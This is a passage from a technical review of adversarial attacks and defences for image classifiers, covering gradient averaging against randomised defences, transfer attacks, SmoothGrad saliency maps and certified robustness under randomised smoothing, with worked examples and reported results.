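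Averaging accounts for only some of the 32 points, since AutoPGD without averaging already reached 12%. The original attack had also found but not returned an adversarial example for 33% of the images, about as many as the defence seemed to survive. Keeping the best image could therefore have removed most of the apparent robustness on its own, although some of those successes may have been luck because the defence is random. The defence chooses a new transformation for each prediction, so the 200 samples probably averaged over both the Gaussian noise and the transformations.

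### Ensemble everything everywhere

Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed this defence in 2024. It makes copies of the image at several resolutions, adds Gaussian noise, random shifts and colour changes, and feeds the whole stack to one network. Separate classifiers use the network's intermediate layers to score each class, and a rule called CrossMax combines the scores. CrossMax subtracts each layer's largest score, then each class's largest score, and outputs the third-highest adjusted score for each class. At most two layers contribute to a class's final score, and a small change to the image can switch which two.

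One argument for the defence was that its gradients look meaningful. An attack that starts from a blank image and aims for "cat" draws cat-like features. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, answer that such gradients are common in robust networks but don't guarantee robustness. They also tested the original attack by retraining the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one only 60% of the time.

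Their own attack combined several known methods. The table shows robust accuracy on 100 images at a budget of 8/255, averaged over ten runs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, as in the original evaluation | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Also replacing CrossMax with a mean during the attack | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging over the defence's randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
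| Also more steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Taking the better of this attack and a second one based on AutoPGD gives 10.9% and 13.6%, which round to the headline figures of 11% and 14%.

The attack averaged gradients over repeated passes with new draws of the defence's own randomness, which is EoT, and added no other noise. Because the defence adds Gaussian noise to the image, EoT also smooths the loss to some extent. The step that introduced EoT accounts for 5.1 of the 50.5 points lost on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 of the 34.1 on CIFAR-100, or roughly a tenth. The last step used up to 100 draws but also included other changes. Even if the draws caused all of that step's drop, averaging would explain 42% of the total drop on CIFAR-10 and 25% on CIFAR-100. Replacing CrossMax alone explains 42% and 36%.

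Loss plots suggest that extra noise would have added little. The loss surface had large spikes, but most disappeared when Zhang and colleagues fixed the defence's random choices, so the spikes came mainly from that randomness rather than from the underlying network.

The first version of the evaluation contained an error. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured its budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. After k stages, a pixel value could have moved by k times 8/255, and the final perturbations were up to ten times too large. Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the mistake. The corrected PGD attack saves its images to disk, and a separate program tests them against the original defence and data.

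### When the defence adds the Gaussian noise

Adaptive Denoising Purification also adds Gaussian noise to the image, with σ = 0.25, then removes the noise with a generative model and averages the predictions from ten such runs. Its developers reported 69.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues reduced this to 33.7% with ten steps of AutoPGD and 200 draws per step. They also backpropagated through the denoising, which the developers had replaced with the identity function when computing gradients, so the drop can't be attributed to averaging alone.

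Averaging can also make an attack worse. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) presents ROSS, which detects images unlike those in the training data by scoring noisy copies of each image and combining the scores. Its developers attacked it on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255, using either ordinary PGD on the underlying scoring function or gradients averaged over five noisy copies. The averaged attack was weaker and left the detector's error rate about 7 points lower. They also cite an earlier finding that such averaging helps only when σ is 0.5 or more. If the underlying function is already smooth, a single gradient gives a good direction and averaging mainly adds sampling error. The test used only five copies, so it doesn't show how well an attack with a larger average would work.

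### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Recent evaluations usually average over the defence's own randomness, and much less often over noise added to the input. *Keep It Real* used a different control that is easy to copy, which was to replace a defence's gradient with random noise. It tried this on a compression defence that had survived 400 steps of PGD at large budgets when the others failed. The replacement made little difference to the attack, so the gradient had been useless. Another defence had a spiky loss surface but kept 19.2% accuracy at 4/255 when it reconstructed images more realistically, against 7.7% when it did not. The paper treats this gain as real robustness because the loss surface was no spikier with the more realistic reconstructions. Averaging gradients over Gaussian noise would test this directly.

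Two defences from 2026 protect only against attackers who see the network's output scores. One of them, Random Logit Scaling (RLS), randomly rescales the scores. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tested it with Square Attack, repeating each query up to ten times in the main experiment and averaging the outputs. With this averaging, the attack succeeded almost 80% of the time against one older randomised defence, while RLS still cut the success rate by at least about 45%.

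*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) puts jumps into the loss that such an attacker measures. It reports strong results on ImageNet, even in the worst case, where the attacker adapts to the defence. No independent test appears to exist. Comparing losses over a wide enough noise scale would average out the jumps, but would still mislead the attacker if the overall trend were also wrong. An attacker with access to the network can avoid both defences by computing the loss from the unaltered scores.

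*DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) makes the strongest claim to withstand averaged gradients. The defence puts four small filters in front of an existing ImageNet classifier and picks one at random for each prediction. Training pushes the gradients computed through different filters towards unrelated directions, so averaging them gives an attacker little useful information. In the main tests at 4/255, with 40 steps of PGD and five draws per step, the defence kept 48% to 57% accuracy on four networks.

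Five draws are not enough, since accuracy in the group's own further test on a vision transformer fell from 57.6% with five draws to 44.4% with ten and 38.6% with 20, and was still falling. At a perturbation size of 8/255, it fell from 37.5% to 18.5%. An attacker also doesn't need to sample, because there are only four filters and computing one gradient for each gives the exact average. Five random draws include all four filters only 23% of the time.

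Guesmi and Shafique offer two checks as evidence that DRIFT does not mask gradients. One compares the slope computed by backpropagation with the measured change in the loss along random directions of length 1. The median mismatch was 0.005 to 0.008, which they consider small. But the median gradient had length 1.67, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. The slope along a random direction is therefore typically about 1.67/√150,528, or 0.004, which is smaller than the mismatch. Part of the mismatch may come from replacing the filters with the identity function on the backward pass.

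The other check is a plot of the loss averaged over 128 draws, which looks smooth. The plot extends 3/255 along each of two random unit vectors, which is about 0.2% of the length of a full-budget perturbation (6.1). It is therefore good evidence against very fine ripples, but not against broader ones.

One of the paper's attacks, VMI-FGSM, corrects each gradient using gradients at five randomly chosen nearby images. It was run on the classifier without its filters. On all four networks tested, it was the strongest of the eight attacks that ignored the defence, and it beat plain PGD by more than ten points. On ResNet-v2 it left 53.4% accuracy, about the same as the 53.8% left by PGD with full knowledge of the filters. This is a warning sign about the latter attack, because full knowledge of the filters should give it a clear advantage.

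No independent evaluation of DRIFT appears to have been published. A first evaluation could attack the model using the exact average over the four filters, continue until the loss stops rising, and then repeat the attack with Gaussian noise on the input to see whether accuracy falls further.

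## The same average in transfer attacks, saliency maps and randomised smoothing

Researchers also average input gradients over random noise in work on transfer attacks, saliency maps and randomised smoothing, for purposes unrelated to gradient masking. The calculation is almost the same, but the function being differentiated, the amount of noise and the test of success differ.

| Use | Function differentiated | Noise scale, in levels out of 255 | Noisy copies | Test of success |
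|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer attack | Loss of a network the attacker holds | 15 to 20 | 20 | Does the image fool another network? |
| Saliency map | Score of one class | 26 to 51 | 50 | No agreed test |
| Attack on randomised smoothing | Average probability of the correct class | 31 to 255 | Up to 128 | Does the defended classifier's vote change? |

### Transfer attacks

In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples on a source network and uses them against a target network that they can't inspect. Wu and colleagues reason that two accurate networks must separate the classes in roughly the same places, so their losses share broad trends but differ in their small fluctuations. A step along the source's raw gradient uses part of the allowed perturbation to follow fluctuations that the target doesn't have. Averaging the gradient over Gaussian noise removes them.

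Wu and colleagues call such gradients "shattered", a term from earlier work on how gradients in ordinary deep networks come to resemble noise. Unlike the shattered gradients that Athalye and colleagues studied, these gradients exist and are correct, and they come from a network with no defence. Wu and colleagues conclude that normally trained networks also mask their gradients to some extent.

In one plot, they split ResNet-34's raw gradient for a single image into a part along the averaged gradient (from 1,000 noisy copies) and a remainder at right angles to it. A small move in either direction changed ResNet-34's answer. A small move along the averaged gradient also changed DenseNet-121's answer, but even a large move along the remainder did not.

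Their main test used ImageNet pictures, a budget of 15 levels, σ = 15 and 20 copies at each of five steps. The plain attack took 100 steps, so both attacks computed 100 gradients per image. The table shows the share of images that fooled the target.

| Source | Target | Plain gradient | Averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-152 | 50.1% | 80.6% |
| ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 | 52.5% | 81.3% |
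| ResNet-34 | VGG-13 | 53.8% | 74.8% |
| VGG-13 | ResNet-152 | 14.3% | 33.5% |
| VGG-13 | VGG-19 | 90.6% | 96.4% |

Extra computation can't explain these gains, though it can explain many of the gains against defences. Nor did running the plain attack for 100 steps make it transfer worse by fitting the source model too closely. In a separate experiment, VGG-13 examples made with 100 plain steps fooled DenseNet-121 24.1% of the time, against 15.9% with only five.

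Averaging helps little when the source has learned the task badly. Examples made on LeNet, a small network with 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10, fooled ResNet-20 in 30.8% of cases without averaging and 31.7% with it, even though the averaged attack used 20 times as many gradients. Averaging works well when several good sources are combined. With three ResNets as the source, DenseNet-121 left the correct class out of its top five for 43.0% of images without averaging and 75.5% with it.

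The adversarial examples made with averaged gradients also survived rotation, blurring and JPEG compression better than ordinary ones, even though the attack had averaged only over Gaussian noise.

### Variance tuning

Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, use the neighbouring gradients as a correction. At each step they take the gradient at the current image and add

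$$v_t=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla L(x_{t-1}+r_i)-\nabla L(x_{t-1})$$

which is the averaged gradient at the previous image minus the raw gradient there. They call this the "gradient variance", although it is a difference between two gradients and not a variance in the statistical sense. They use m = 20 and draw the noise r_i uniformly from a range 1.5 times the budget. At their budget of 16 levels, this noise has a standard deviation of about 14 levels, close to the 15 that Wu and colleagues chose.

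If the correction came from the current image, adding it to the raw gradient would give exactly the averaged gradient. The one-step delay seems to bring back the fluctuations, but momentum removes most of them. The attack follows a running total of its corrected gradients, and Wang and He don't let older terms decay. Leaving aside the rescaling of each term, the total after T steps is

$$\nabla L(x_{T-1})+\sum_{s=0}^{T-2}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla L(x_s+r_{s,i})$$

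where r_{s,i} is the noise drawn at image x_s. All the raw gradients cancel except the latest. Variance tuning is therefore close to ordinary averaging with momentum, plus one raw gradient that matters most in the first few steps. On a very rugged surface, that one gradient could still spoil the early steps.

On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with Inception-v3 as the source model, variance tuning raised the success rate of a momentum attack against Inception-v4 from 43.6% to 71.7%. Against three adversarially trained networks, the rates rose from 6–13% to 17–33%. These comparisons are less fair than the one by Wu and colleagues, because variance tuning needs 21 gradients per step and the plain momentum attack needs one.

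Newer attacks also sample neighbouring images, but some look for the worst neighbours as well as averaging over all of them. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, reports that Maximin Expected Flatness (MEF) has the highest success rate in one group of attacks. MEF samples neighbours of the current image to approximate the least favourable ones, so that the adversarial example ends up where the loss is high throughout its surroundings.

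### SmoothGrad

A saliency map shades each pixel by how strongly it affects a network's answer. The simplest version is the gradient of a class's score with respect to the input, and it usually looks grainy, with bright pixels scattered over the picture. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) proposed averaging the maps of many noisy copies of the input.

Their reasoning resembles the attackers'. They tracked the derivatives for one pixel along a path between two images that look identical to people. The derivatives fluctuated sharply, although the network classified every image on the path correctly.

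Smilkov and colleagues recommend a noise scale of 10% to 20% of the image's range of values, and saw little change in the maps when they averaged more than 50 noisy copies. For a picture that uses the full range, that noise scale is 26 to 51 levels, three to six times the usual attack budget of 8, but a saliency map has no budget to limit the noise. They chose these settings by eye, because no one knows what the correct map looks like, and found that the best noise level depends on the image.

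### What the averaged map represents

The simplest description of the average used in the attack is that it is the exact gradient of a smoothed model. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point this out for the average of signed derivatives in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, and add that it stops being true if the program takes absolute values before averaging.

Taking absolute values before averaging, instead of after, makes a large difference. For the earlier example with slope 1 + 10 cos(1000x), averaging the signed slopes gives about 1, but averaging their absolute values gives about 6.4, which mostly measures the ripple. A map that averages absolute values can highlight a pixel because its effect is erratic. Smilkov and colleagues average signed derivatives in their formula and treat absolute values as a choice for displaying the map, while Sarpong and Commey define SmoothGrad with the absolute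 value inside the average. Two maps called SmoothGrad may therefore show different quantities.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, give a second description. Suppose someone runs the network f on many noisy copies and fits the best linear formula to its outputs. With unlimited samples, the coefficient for input value i is

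$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}\big(f(x+\eta),\,\eta_i\big)}{\sigma^2}$$

This is the score-function formula for the smoothed gradient, so by Stein's lemma SmoothGrad gives the same answer. The map therefore shows the slopes of the best linear fit to the network around the image. SmoothGrad needs far fewer samples, since in their bounds the number grows with the logarithm of d for SmoothGrad and slightly faster than d for the linear fit.

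They also prove that if the raw gradient never exceeds K, the averaged map changes at a rate of at most K/(2σ) as the image changes. The constant appears to be too small by a factor of two. For |x|, K is 1, so the bound would be 0.5/σ, but the smoothed slope changes at a rate of 0.8/σ at the kink. A bound of K/σ holds, and it still supports the conclusion that more noise gives a more stable map.

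A third account denies that SmoothGrad smooths anything. Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, expand the average as a series. For one input value it begins

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f'(x+\eta)\big]=f'(x)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}f'''(x)+\frac{\sigma^4}{8}f^{(5)}(x)+\dots$$

They see the raw gradient plus higher derivatives, but no term for smoothing. However, the higher derivatives do the smoothing together. If the slope is cos(kx), the series becomes

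$$\cos(kx)\left(1-\frac{k^2\sigma^2}{2}+\frac{k^4\sigma^4}{8}-\dots\right)=e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}\cos(kx)$$

which is the shrinking ripple from the discussion of the noise scale. The series is also a poor guide to ReLU networks. Their higher derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so it would predict that averaging changes nothing. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that real networks lack the smoothness their theorem needs, and rely on the fact that smooth functions can approximate them.

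### Is a clearer map a truer explanation?

A clearer map accurately explains the smoothed model, which may behave differently from the network that made the decision. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, call the squared difference between the two models' gradients the "explanation gap". They estimate it from the change in a map's average spatial frequency, a measure of graininess.

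On a ReLU network trained on Imagenette, SmoothGrad lowered this frequency by 27%, the largest change among the methods compared. The reduction was much smaller on two networks trained on ImageNet, about 6% on a ResNet-50 and under 1% on a vision transformer. This measure reflects only how much finer or coarser the map became, not whether the lost detail mattered.

The same group trained a network with a smoothed version of the ReLU. Its raw gradient map was less grainy than the SmoothGrad map of the ReLU network, and averaging changed it by only about 3%. This approach only helps someone who is free to train and use a different network.

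In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether maps gave enough information and whether they trusted the classification. Such ratings measure how convincing a map is, which is weak evidence that it is faithful, because people can find a wrong map convincing. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, notes that visual inspection can't establish whether a map is faithful. It describes an earlier test that removed the pixels a map ranked highest and retrained the network to measure how much worse it became. Several methods did little better than a random ranking, although later work found that how the removed pixels are filled in can distort such tests.

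Another common test replaces the network's weights with random ones and checks whether the map changes. Sarpong and Commey list SmoothGrad as passing, while Agarwal and colleagues cite work by the team that introduced this test as evidence that SmoothGrad may be unfaithful. Both can be right, because passing only requires the map to depend on the weights, which is a much weaker requirement than identifying the pixels that matter.

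*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) suggests that meaningful directions may show up more clearly in local averages than in single gradients. The transfer attacks partly support this, since the averaged direction also fools other networks and so must reflect something they have in common. But in the plot by Wu and colleagues, a small move along the part of the gradient that averaging removes was enough to change ResNet-34's own answer. At least for that image, the network's decision depended on the removed detail. A SmoothGrad map is therefore better at showing broad features that many networks use than at showing everything one network is sensitive to.

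### When the defender adds the noise

Randomised smoothing uses the average as a defence. The defender runs an ordinary base network on many noisy copies of the image and returns the class that gets the most votes. If no class leads clearly enough, the classifier abstains. The defender usually trains the base network on noisy images so that it can classify them correctly.

An attacker now has no noise scale to choose. The defender's σ is part of the deployed classifier, so the smoothed function is the real target and its gradient carries no bias from smoothing. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, designed an attack for this case. Votes change in whole steps and are hard to differentiate, so the attack lowers the average probability of the correct class instead. If p(x + η) is the probability that the base network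 gives to that class, the attacker maximises

$$-\log\mathbb{E}\big[p(x+\eta)\big]\qquad\text{and not}\qquad\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(x+\eta)\big]$$

The first expression is the loss of the averaged prediction, which is much closer to what the defender uses. The second is the smoothed loss used against masked gradients. A few very badly classified noisy copies can raise this loss by themselves.

### Where the logarithm goes

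With m noisy copies, let p_i be the probability of the correct class for copy i, and let ℓ_i = −log p_i be its loss. The two gradients are

$$\nabla\Big(-\log\frac{1}{m}\sum_i p_i\Big)=\sum_i\frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}\,\nabla\ell_i
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\nabla\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_i\ell_i\Big)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_i\nabla\ell_i$$

Both average the same gradients, but the first gives more weight to copies that the network still classifies confidently and correctly. The two are identical when there is only one copy.

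They can disagree even with only two copies and one pixel. Suppose the first copy's probability for the correct class is 0.80 and falls by 1 per unit increase in the pixel, while the second copy's is 0.01 and rises by 0.1 per unit.

| | First copy | Second copy | Combined gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the copy's loss | 1.25 | −10 | |
| Weight with the log outside | 98.8% | 1.2% | 1.11 |
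| Weight with the log inside | 50% | 50% | −4.38 |

With the log outside the average, the attack raises the pixel. Raising it by 0.05 changes the probabilities to 0.75 and 0.015, so their average falls from 0.405 to 0.383, as the attacker wants. With the log inside, the attack lowers the pixel instead. Lowering it by 0.05 changes the probabilities to 0.85 and 0.005, which raises the average loss from 2.41 to 2.73 but also raises the average probability to 0.428. The attack has slightly worsened the result on a copy that was already misclassified, while making the defended classifier more confident in the right answer.

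Salman and colleagues report that earlier attacks that took the logarithm before averaging were ineffective against smoothed classifiers. Their own attack averages over m noisy copies, then takes the logarithm and backpropagates. This estimate is biased for any finite m, because the expected logarithm of a sample average differs from the logarithm of the true mean. The bias shrinks as m grows.

On CIFAR-10, the attack with m = 1 was weaker than ordinary PGD on the base network. It improved as m rose to 128, with no noticeable gain after that. The group also tried the score-function estimator, which gives an unbiased gradient of the average probability and works even on the votes themselves, but the attack was weak even with 512 samples. They suspect high variance, and a rough calculation supports this. At σ = 0.25 and p near 0.9, the average of 512 samples has a random error of about 0.16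 per pixel value, while the typical size of the true derivatives is at most about 0.03. Part of this error was avoidable, because they used the basic form of the estimator, without subtracting a baseline or pairing opposite noise.

### Why a certificate survives

For each image, randomised smoothing can also give a certified radius, which is a distance within which no perturbation changes the vote. Salman and colleagues restate the formula, due to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter. If the base network returns the leading class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, the radius is

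$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The proof asks how fast an attacker could possibly change these probabilities. By the score-function formula, the slope of p_A in a direction u of length 1 is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(u\cdot\eta)\,\mathbf{1}_A(x+\eta)\big]$$

where 1_A equals 1 if the base network returns class A and 0 otherwise. For a given p_A, this slope is steepest if the network returns A exactly on the copies that the noise has carried furthest along u. In that worst case it equals φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A))/σ, so Φ⁻¹(p_A) can't change faster than 1/σ per unit of distance. The same limit applies to the runner-up. The gap between Φ⁻¹(p_A) and Φ⁻¹(p_B) therefore closes at a rate of at most 2/σ, and the two classes can't draw level before distance R.

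This argument doesn't depend on the base network's gradients, which may be zero, misleading or undefined, and it holds even if the network is full of jumps. A masked defence such as k-winners-take-all seems robust only until someone finds a better attack, whereas a certificate rests on a limit that applies to every attack within the radius, including future ones.

The guarantee covers only a limited radius. With p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.1 and σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.32, which is only about 1.5 levels per value when spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image. The defender also has to estimate the probabilities by sampling. Salman and colleagues use 100,000 copies per image and accept a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Even if all the votes agree, this sample supports a radius of only about 3.8σ. Raising σ raises this limit, but it also makes the images harder to classify.

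Salman and colleagues used their attack to train better base networks. On CIFAR-10, this raised the share of test images that were correctly classified and certified from 43% to 57% at radius 0.5, and from 12% to 24% at radius 1.75. A perturbation of 8/255 on every value, the largest that the usual per-pixel budget allows, has length 1.74, so at least about 24% of the test images also withstand every attack within that budget. However, one of the networks that reached 24% classified only 47% of unaltered images correctly.

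An attack is still useful when a certificate exists, because the attack gives an upper bound on the true robustness and the certificate gives a lower bound. The new networks' certified accuracies were higher than the older smoothed networks' accuracies under attack, so the new networks were more robust at those radii. A stronger attack on the older networks could only widen the difference.
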